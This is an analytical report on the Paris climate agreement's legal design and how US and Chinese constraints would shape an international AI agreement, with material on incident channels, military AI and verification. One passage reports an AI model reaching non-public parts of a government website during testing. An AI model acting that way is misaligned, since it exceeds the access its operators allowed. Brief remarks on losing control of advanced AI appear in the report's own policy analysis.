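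States also have less freedom under the Agreement than negotiators assumed in 2015, because the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion set minimum standards for both their targets and their efforts. The court held that countries outside the climate treaties have duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that apply to all states, so leaving Paris and the Convention does not free the United States from every climate obligation.

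### Pledges, policies and warming

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected 3–3.5°C of warming this century, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. In October 2026, UNEP projected 2.6°C if countries fulfil their latest pledges and 2.8°C if they continue their current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*. The Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

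Small year-to-year changes in projected warming do not mean much. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gave a lower projection under pledges, of 2.3–2.5°C. UNEP attributed part of the improvement to changes in its methods and said that the US exit from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of it.

UNEP now thinks warming is bound to exceed 1.5°C by a substantial margin, and it measures pledges against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The next table compares the cuts countries have pledged with the cuts they would need, all relative to 2025 emissions.

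| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Full implementation of the new NDCs | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that returns to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Emissions have not yet clearly started to fall. They were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. However, growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

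UNEP's two projections help show how much of this is due to the targets' legal character. Projected warming is 0.2°C higher under current policies than under governments' pledges, because governments are not on track to do what they promised. Even if they fully met today's pledges, warming would reach 2.6°C, which is 0.6°C above a 2°C limit. A legal duty to meet targets would mainly narrow the 0.2°C gap, since the larger one exists because the pledges themselves are too weak.

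It is uncertain how much of the world's shortfall came from weak pledges and how much from unkept ones, because UNEP's 2025 figures implied a gap of 0.3–0.5°C between projected warming under current policies and under the pledges. Binding targets could also have led governments to pledge less, as Stern predicted, or to pledge more because they were more confident that others would deliver. The figures therefore can't show what a binding treaty would have achieved. But they are evidence against blaming the shortfall chiefly on broken pledges, because the pledges were too small to begin with.

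Crediting the Agreement with the improvement since 2015 is just as difficult. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. The Agreement may have encouraged both through its goals and its five-year cycle of new targets. But cheaper renewable energy also helped make the Agreement possible, by giving governments confidence that they could cut emissions affordably. Some of the later progress would probably have happened without any treaty.

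Comparing countries does not isolate the effect of legal form either, because they differ in too many other ways. Wirth notes that the EU and Norway described their 2015 targets as internationally binding in their submissions, whereas India had insisted that its target not be binding. Preliminary figures for 2025 show emissions falling in the EU and India, and rising in China and the United States. A single year's emissions also depend heavily on weather and economic growth.

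### Does being bound, or being watched, change behaviour?

Just before the Paris agreement was adopted, Bodansky wrote in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), an extract published by the Carnegie Council, that an agreement's effect depends on how demanding its commitments are, how many countries join and how well they comply. Binding form might improve compliance but lead to weaker commitments and fewer participants.

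To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a binding treaty covers a quarter of global emissions, requires a 10 per cent cut and achieves full compliance. Global emissions fall by 2.5 per cent. Now suppose a non-binding agreement covers 95 per cent of emissions, with pledges to cut 8 per cent, but countries deliver only half of what they pledged. Global emissions fall by 3.8 per cent. If countries delivered only a quarter, emissions would fall by 1.9 per cent, less than under the binding treaty. Which design cuts emissions more therefore depends on quantities that nobody knew in 2015, such as the share of their pledges that countries would deliver.

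To measure the split's gains and costs, a researcher would have to vary an agreement's legal form while holding everything else constant, which is nearly impossible. Bodansky thought the best evidence that governments take legal commitments more seriously was indirect, namely that they are more careful about accepting them. This caution would be irrational if binding form made no difference. But it shows what governments expect, which may not match what they later do.

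Non-binding commitments can work under some conditions. Bodansky's example is the 1975 Helsinki Declaration, which was explicitly not a treaty. In it, the Soviet bloc and Western countries made political promises on human rights and other subjects. Regular review conferences drew attention to the Soviet bloc's human rights record and gave campaigners there something to organise around. Paris has similar reviews, but campaigners need enough freedom and public support to use them.

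Laboratory evidence on review is less encouraging. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of volunteers set a collective target, make individual pledges and then decide how much to contribute. Some groups also had a review process. Review led people to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but it had little effect on what they contributed.

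The experiment suggests that review may improve promises more than conduct, so the pledges made under Paris may overstate its effect. But the laboratory volunteers did not answer to voters, newspapers or courts at home, and supporters of review expect it to work mostly through these. The experiment also did not test binding targets, so it cannot show that a Kyoto-style treaty would have done better.

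*Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues, 2023) surveyed hundreds of climate policy experts, who expected public criticism to be most effective in countries with good political institutions, a public worried about climate change, and ambitious, credible targets. If they are right, the agreement's review process puts the most pressure on the governments that need it least. The survey measured expert opinion, not government behaviour, but the American record since 2025 is consistent with their view.

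### Could governments have chosen better?

Stern defended the design in a speech at Yale in April 2018, ten months after Trump announced the first exit. In *The future of the Paris climate regime* (Stern, 2018), he repeated his 2014 argument that binding targets would have kept countries out or led them to promise less, and he called a system with strict penalties "undoable". The Paris design instead relied on countries doing more out of concern for their reputations.

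The history of the negotiations strongly supports Stern's claim that binding targets could not have been agreed, at least in a treaty that included the United States, China and India. His claim about lower targets remains untested. Business Today reports that some of the pledges made in 2025 were weaker than the country's existing policies, so governments sometimes set cautious targets even when they have no legal duty to meet them. They might have been even more cautious under a binding treaty.

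Stern's bet on reputation has so far only partly succeeded. He hoped that attitudes to climate change would shift as they had on smoking, but admitted that there was "still a long way to go". He also said that Paris would succeed only if it contributed meaningfully to deep cuts in emissions. Nearly 200 countries still took part in COP31 after the second American exit, which is some evidence that the system can withstand strain, but their pledges do not yet amount to the cuts he had in mind.

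Stern urged other governments to think long term and not make an American return harder. He said the United States had to be in the Agreement "with both feet" for it to work over time. This advice was sensible when the United States looked likely to return and stay. After two exits, other governments have to consider what a third American membership would be worth, since the next president could end it again. Nevitt and Patel argue that the repeated reversals have damaged American credibility and other countries' ability to coordinate.

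Before Trump's first exit, Luke Kemp, a researcher on climate governance, argued in *US-Proofing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2017) that governments had shaped the treaty around American participation and left it vulnerable to a change in US policy. He proposed letting individual US states take part and using trade measures, such as charges on carbon-intensive imports, against countries outside the agreement. Leaving would then carry an economic cost for the United States, and the treaty could work without its federal government.

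Kemp was right about the weakness, but his remedy would probably have strengthened the treaty's resilience more than its legal force. Without the United States in the negotiations, the EU might well have secured a duty to implement NDCs. But China and India would still have refused a duty to achieve them, and rich countries would not have accepted that duty on their own, so the targets could have stayed non-binding.

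A treaty that authorised trade restrictions might also have lost the support of some developing countries that the split had won over in 2015. India had worried in Durban that rich countries would restrict imports in the name of the climate.

Many American states have meanwhile tried to fill part of the gap by promising to keep to the Paris targets whatever the federal government does. At COP31 Jess Gasper Jr., the environment minister of the Marshall Islands, said that state and local decisions "can make a major difference", according to Volcovici. But under the Agreement, a state such as California cannot join or submit an NDC, and it has no duty to report its emissions to other countries.

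## What limits would the United States and China bring to an AI agreement?

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so an agreement that lacked either one would leave out much of what it was meant to govern, as Kyoto did. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed on any binding rule for the companies that develop AI or the armed forces that use it.

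### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 brought new promises of dialogue. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had made the two governments' dealings on AI more practical. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less certain that the new channels would achieve much.

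On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He left American export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

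Xi was then in Washington on a state visit. When it ended, each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
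| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | The two countries agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

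These commitments are almost certainly not legally binding. An informal document can be a treaty, and in 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain. But in September 2026 the United States and China issued separate statements, which did not use the same name for the talks and included nothing about ratification, entry into force or withdrawal. The Chinese list also included the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo. A government that failed to report an incident would break a political promise rather than a legal obligation.

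It would also be hard to show that a government had broken that promise, because the two sides have not said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives an example from June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Nothing published so far shows whether the United States would have to tell China about such an event. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

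### Did the November dialogue take place?

There is no clear public evidence that the round of US-China AI talks scheduled for November took place, at least as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as scheduled for November and did not mention that it had happened.

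Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so either government could count that meeting as the promised exchange. Abiri thought the September agreement was a good first step, but pointed out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### What did they agree about military AI?

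The main evidence for an agreement on military AI is a television interview that Bessent gave the day after the Shenzhen meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Elsewhere he limits the rule to major military actions, or to the launch of a major operation.

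Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses each target and fires without asking anyone. The general would have followed the narrowest version of the rule, because a human launched the operation, but broken the broadest.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not settle which version is right. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military AI or any agreement on it. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, and China had already accepted the narrower commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024, so Bessent may well be right. But other governments have only one side's description of the agreement. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to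 keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The two armed forces also plan to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the list China published in September. Such memorandums are usually political documents, so this one may not create legal duties either. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship's stability last.

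### Is there a parent treaty for AI?

Obama could rely on the climate convention as a parent treaty, but the Senate has approved no general treaty on AI. The closest candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024, but it mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Senate has not approved it, and China has not signed it.

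Older weapons treaties could support narrower agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1974 and China joined ten years later, obliges its members to take any measures necessary to prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory. If the two governments agreed that developers must check whether their models could help someone make such a weapon, a US president could present this as carrying out an existing duty. The argument would not cover checks on whether a model might escape its developers' control, because the treaty does not deal with that danger.

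Both countries also belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for years and could adopt a protocol on them. But joining the convention does not commit a country to later protocols, and the Senate has voted on the ones the United States joined. The convention therefore gives the two countries a place to negotiate, but probably not a way to avoid a Senate vote.

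### Which federal laws could support a duty on developers?

The United States has no federal law on the safety of advanced AI comparable to the Clean Air Act, which Obama relied on to cut emissions. But several laws give the government power over parts of the subject.

| Source of power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Making developers report on training and safety tests | Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them |
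| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Licensing exports of chips, software and technology | Does not give general control over how companies develop AI at home |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914 | Acting against companies that mislead the public about safety | Does not oblige a company to promise anything |
| Government purchasing | Requiring safety tests in federal contracts | A company can refuse the contract |

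The best precedent is Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. In October 2023, he issued an executive order under the Act that required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. The requirement applied above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Existing statutes probably provide some support for a duty to collect and share basic information about advanced models, so a later president could try to restore the order without a new law.

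A duty to stop dangerous models would be much harder to support. Suppose the United States promised that no American company would release a model that failed an agreed safety test. If a company wanted to release a failed model to American customers anyway, none of the laws in the table would clearly allow the president to stop it. The United States could then breach the agreement because of a private decision that its government had no power to prevent. Obama's lawyers had the same worry about a binding emissions target.

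A president could claim that an old law grants the necessary power, for example that the Defense Production Act allows the government to license AI models. But this is risky after the Supreme Court's 2022 decision against the Clean Power Plan, in which the Court was reluctant to find a power of great economic importance in old, general wording.

### The White House Accord

For now the US government relies on promises from companies. In September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

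The Accord could make it easier for the United States to carry out an international agreement. If the largest developers already pay for outside audits, a president can easily promise to encourage audits. But the Accord does not give a president the authority to promise that every developer will have one. The companies are not parties to any agreement with China, and a voluntary commitment does not bind a new competitor that never signed it. A company that publicly claimed to have met its commitments when it had not might face action under American consumer law for deceiving consumers, but that law would give China no right to complain.

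The Accord is still useful evidence about what developers will accept. If auditors can examine advanced models without exposing trade secrets, Congress will have a tested practice to write into law.

### How far do the president's own powers reach?

The September dialogue and incident channel fall well within the president's power to communicate with other governments. But a president can warn China only about incidents the American government knows about, so the channel doesn't help if a company hides an accident. A reliable promise to report would therefore need a law, or at least a firm arrangement, that requires companies to tell the government about accidents.

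As commander-in-chief, the president can also order the armed forces to keep humans involved in their decisions. If the Shenzhen understanding was a political commitment to do this, it did not need congressional approval, but a binding version might. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, the executive branch may not oblige the United States to limit its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" without an Article II treaty or a law passed by Congress. President Nixon sought approval from both houses in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that limited nuclear missile launchers.

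Lawyers could argue about whether a rule on human involvement counts as such a limit, since it would restrict how the armed forces use their weapons without reducing the number they may have. But a rule that prevented the use of an entire class of fast, fully autonomous defences would be hard to call militarily insignificant.

These limits allow roughly the following duties.

| Duty | Could a president accept it alone? |
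|---|---|
| Holding talks and passing on known incidents | Yes |
| Requiring developers to report training and tests | Probably, while the Defense Production Act remains available |
| Testing models for help with biological weapons | Arguably, with support from the existing treaty |
| Preventing the release of unsafe models | Probably not without a new law |
| Binding limits on military AI | Not if they are militarily significant |

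### The Senate, the new Congress and Trump

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings on AI and, if they agree among themselves, bring bills to a vote. Their majorities do not bring an Article II treaty much closer. A treaty would still need votes from both parties, because neither has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s.

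An ordinary law looks more achievable because it could both impose duties on developers and authorise an agreement with China. But most bills effectively need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators delay a bill by refusing to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

Any agreement would also need the president's support, and Trump does not appear to want one that restricts AI companies. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported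 as a rejection of global rules. At the UN a year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

In 2015, Obama wanted an agreement but faced a hostile Congress. With AI, the main American obstacle is Trump's own opposition, since the law would already let him accept more than he has, such as a duty to share basic safety information. The legal limits would matter more to a successor who wanted strict rules.

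Trump's position could change. He dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, then agreed to the dialogue within weeks. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But Bessent, who heads the American side in these talks, regards the US lead in AI as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he is unlikely to support an agreement that would reduce it.

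### What China wants from international rules

China has fewer domestic legal obstacles. The Standing Committee of its legislature approves important treaties, and the Communist Party controls the legislature. China also has binding rules for AI developers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Chinese leaders could quickly impose an international duty to test models if they accepted one, so China's limits depend on what its leaders are willing to accept.

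China set out its main principles in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI services abroad. It also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. China's concern is broader than its worry about foreign inspectors in the climate talks, because it also wants to keep control over what AI systems tell its citizens.

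The other major theme is equal development. In its 2023 initiative, China claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, and condemns exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. That criticism is aimed at American export controls. In 2024, China made the same case more positively by leading a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

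The American controls have since tightened in some respects. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of them. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could strain the improved relationship.

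The United States has kept chips out of its safety proposals, while China treats access to technology as part of fair governance. An American official who fears Chinese military AI will not trade chips for a promise to hold talks. But a Chinese official has reason to suspect rules that would give China's companies the same duties as American companies but leave them with less computing power. According to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), Xi acknowledged at the Washington summit that the two countries compete in AI but said they had even more reasons to cooperate.

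China also wants more countries involved in governing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. In September 2026 a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. He said the UN should be the "main channel", but that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position gives China allies among developing countries, as in the climate talks, but it conflicts with the Trump administration's refusal to give international bodies control over AI.

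### Binding rules and verification

Chinese leaders speak more readily about common rules than about how to check compliance. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposes that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". He does not say that these should be legally binding or mention inspection, so his proposal could refer to technical standards that companies follow voluntarily as well as to a treaty.

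China has gone further on autonomous weapons, saying since 2018 that it could support a binding ban, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its position paper that year limits them to weapons that kill without any human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch might fall outside the definition. China could therefore accept the ban without giving up much, and the ban would not settle how to check what software a weapon was running.

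China does accept inspection in some fields. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into chemical plants. It has also called for a binding system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, although this carries little risk for China while the United States, which rejected a draft in 2001, remains opposed. But China has not offered foreign inspectors access to its AI companies or data centres.

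AI inspections would be more sensitive than the climate reviews that China accepted in Paris. An emissions inventory contains statistics about power stations and farms. To verify a limit on training advanced models, inspectors might need to know where a country keeps its best chips and what it uses them for, which could expose commercial secrets and military plans.

The United States would have similar objections. Congress's 1998 law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is also much more limited than inspection, since each government could describe its methods without letting the other test a model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could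 obstruct even that.

India shares China's interest in equal access to AI but is more cautious about binding rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global standards and for giving poorer countries access to AI, and India hosted the next summit in New Delhi a year later. In November 2025, its government concluded in guidelines that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. India was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and its diplomats have argued that a binding treaty on them would be premature. China abstained from that vote, and the United States voted in favour. India would probably support an agreement that offered it computing power and training, but resist one that limited its companies before they had caught up.

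## Would those limits produce a Paris-style AI agreement?

If the United States and China negotiated an AI agreement today, their limits would probably push it towards binding duties to report and non-binding promises of restraint. But the agreement might not be a treaty, or the two countries might decide that only binding, verified restrictions were worth having.

### The argument from Paris

A Paris-style AI agreement would legally require every member to publish a plan for managing AI risks and to report on its progress. Each government would choose what went into its plan, and failing to carry it out would not in itself breach the treaty.

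How the United States and China behaved over climate change gives a reason to expect this design. Because of the Senate's two-thirds rule, a president has a reason to prefer duties that do not need a vote, and those are mostly procedural. China refused limits that other governments wanted to set for it, but accepted reporting and review once the text included a promise to respect its sovereignty. In 2026 both governments again found procedure easier, and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel but not to restrain any developer.

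The Senate rule would not necessarily lead to a Paris-style AI agreement, though. A president who wants limits on AI can make them non-binding to avoid a Senate vote, as Obama did with the Paris emissions targets, or try to win the vote, as several presidents did with nuclear arms treaties.

### Proposals for an AI Paris Agreement

Some writers recommend the Paris design for AI. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) argues that a binding global treaty may be unworkable because countries' interests and technical abilities differ too much. It proposes voluntary commitments, shared goals and pressure from other governments, with technical help for developing countries. But it also concludes from earlier research that leaving countries entirely free to set their own goals does not produce results. It therefore recommends adding separate rules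 for different fields of AI under a Paris-like agreement.

In *What AI Governance Demands*, Ana Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, called Paris a useful model because it combined voluntary commitments with regular updates and broad participation. She would add testing, limits and verification from nuclear agreements because the United States and China trust each other so little. Her proposals in the article, reprinted in Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, include mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous systems, and political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments.

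Paris has no such consequences, and China accepted its review system only with a promise that reviews would not be punitive. An agreement with everything on Palacio's list would therefore face many of the objections that countries raised to another agreement like the Kyoto Protocol.

Countries might also promise too little. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that governments can set weak targets under Paris because they expect no penalty, and may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It adds that the United States and China may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate, because each worries about helping the other get ahead. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields recommend a scientific body like the UN's climate panel instead of a treaty. The UN General Assembly created a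 scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

An article in Tech Policy Press instead argues for seeking binding AI commitments early, because the strong momentum for binding climate commitments at the first COP, in Berlin, later declined. Acting before companies and armed forces come to depend on unrestricted AI might help. But early momentum was not enough in the climate talks, because the Berlin conference also ruled out new commitments for developing countries, which helped to keep the United States out of Kyoto.

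### Without a parent treaty, the result could be weaker

Before the Paris conference, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Obama's legal authority to join the agreement came from the climate convention and the Clean Air Act. A president who wanted to join a general AI agreement would have no equivalent treaty or statute to rely on.

Even the closest candidate, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, had 18 countries and the European Union as signatories but was not yet binding in March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes all the other international AI instruments it surveys as non-binding. Harvard International Review reports that critics object to the convention's exceptions for private and military activities. Even if the Senate approved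 it, the convention would therefore give a president little support for new duties on AI companies.

The Trump administration has also been reluctant to claim power over developers. In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on reviewing advanced models before their release. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), the order set up only a voluntary process and disclaimed any mandatory authority. The White House still called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start.

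Under these conditions, the closest climate precedent may be the non-binding Copenhagen Accord of 2009. A president could sign a similar AI agreement without a vote in Congress, but might have to report it to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because it feared that presidents were using executive agreements to bypass the Senate. A 2022 amendment extended the act's reporting requirement to important non-binding instruments.

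The lack of a parent treaty does not rule out a small binding agreement because, by Wirth's account, US law requires only one source of authority. The president's own powers could probably support a simple duty to exchange information about AI, but not duties that companies must carry out.

Governments could also write the parent treaty first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for a framework convention on AI. The convention would set out broad duties and leave the details to later protocols, as the climate convention did. To keep it from staying vague, Maas and Villalobos would list the intended protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them.

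Governments took 23 years to get from the climate convention to Paris. They may move faster on AI after a disaster. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

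### Two rivals may want a harder agreement

The Senate has consented to binding limits on American weapons several times. The following table shows its votes on six nuclear arms treaties. Five were with the Soviet Union or Russia, and the sixth, the Comprehensive Test Ban, is open to all countries.

| Treaty | What it limited | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | 88–2 in 1972 |
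| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | 98–0 in 1990 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of short and medium range | 93–5 in 1988 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range nuclear forces | 93–6 in 1992 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Rejected, 48–51, in 1999 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear forces | 71–26 in 2010 |

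The Senate did not vote on the Threshold Test Ban until 16 years after it was signed, when the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure each other's tests. Many opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban said the United States could not be sure of detecting cheating. Senators therefore pushed for stricter verification in these treaties, whereas negotiators used softer verbs in the Paris Agreement to avoid a Senate vote.

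Two rivals negotiating an AI agreement have good reason to want strict terms. If China missed a climate target, the United States and every other country would suffer slightly more warming. But if China secretly trained a much more capable military AI while the United States held back, the United States could quickly lose a military advantage. A government that kept an unverified promise might end up worse off than if neither side had made one.

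*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls START I perhaps the closest comparison to a limit on AI training, because the treaty combined detailed technical limits with elaborate verification. The comparison also fits the Senate's 1997 climate resolution, which objected to binding the United States without binding China.

Some Chinese experts also look beyond climate for models. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, recommends a system centred on the UN. It cites international nuclear inspections and scientific reviews of climate change as sources of lessons for AI. The paper is not government policy. It also criticises export controls, so a bargain based on its recommendations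 would probably combine inspections with access to technology.

There are several problems with the comparison to arms control:

- **Unequal starting positions.** By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable nuclear forces. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A common limit would ask the leader to give up its lead and might leave the follower permanently behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.
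- **Harder verification.** Satellites could photograph missile silos. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts AI with technologies whose manufacture others can monitor, because AI is code.
- **Less fear.** Finke thinks countries accepted nuclear inspections because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that governments have reached no similar consensus on AI. Even on nuclear weapons, it took 27 years after Hiroshima for the superpowers to agree limits on their arsenals.

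Senate consent did not make these treaties permanent either. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired in 2026. The falling number of votes in favour also suggests that a president would now find it harder to win 67 votes.

The arms control record is still strong evidence that the Senate rule need not lead to non-binding limits. It suggests that binding limits on AI would need two governments that fear the technology more than they fear losing ground to each other, and a way to check compliance that both trust, neither of which exists at present.

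### One breach could undo everyone else's restraint

Climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. If ten countries each promise to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes and one does nothing, the other nine still achieve 90 per cent of the promised cut.

Suppose that any one of ten countries could cause a global disaster by building an AI system that nobody can control. If each country has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise not to build one, independently of the others, the chance that all ten keep their promises is about 60 per cent (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on whoever does least.

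Many AI risks are more like climate change. If nine countries out of ten reduce AI-assisted fraud, people are safer even if the tenth does nothing, so a Paris-style agreement could be useful. The weakest-link comparison applies mainly to the most extreme dangers, such as losing control of a very capable system.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with those dangers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies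 to report. The coalition would also monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>.

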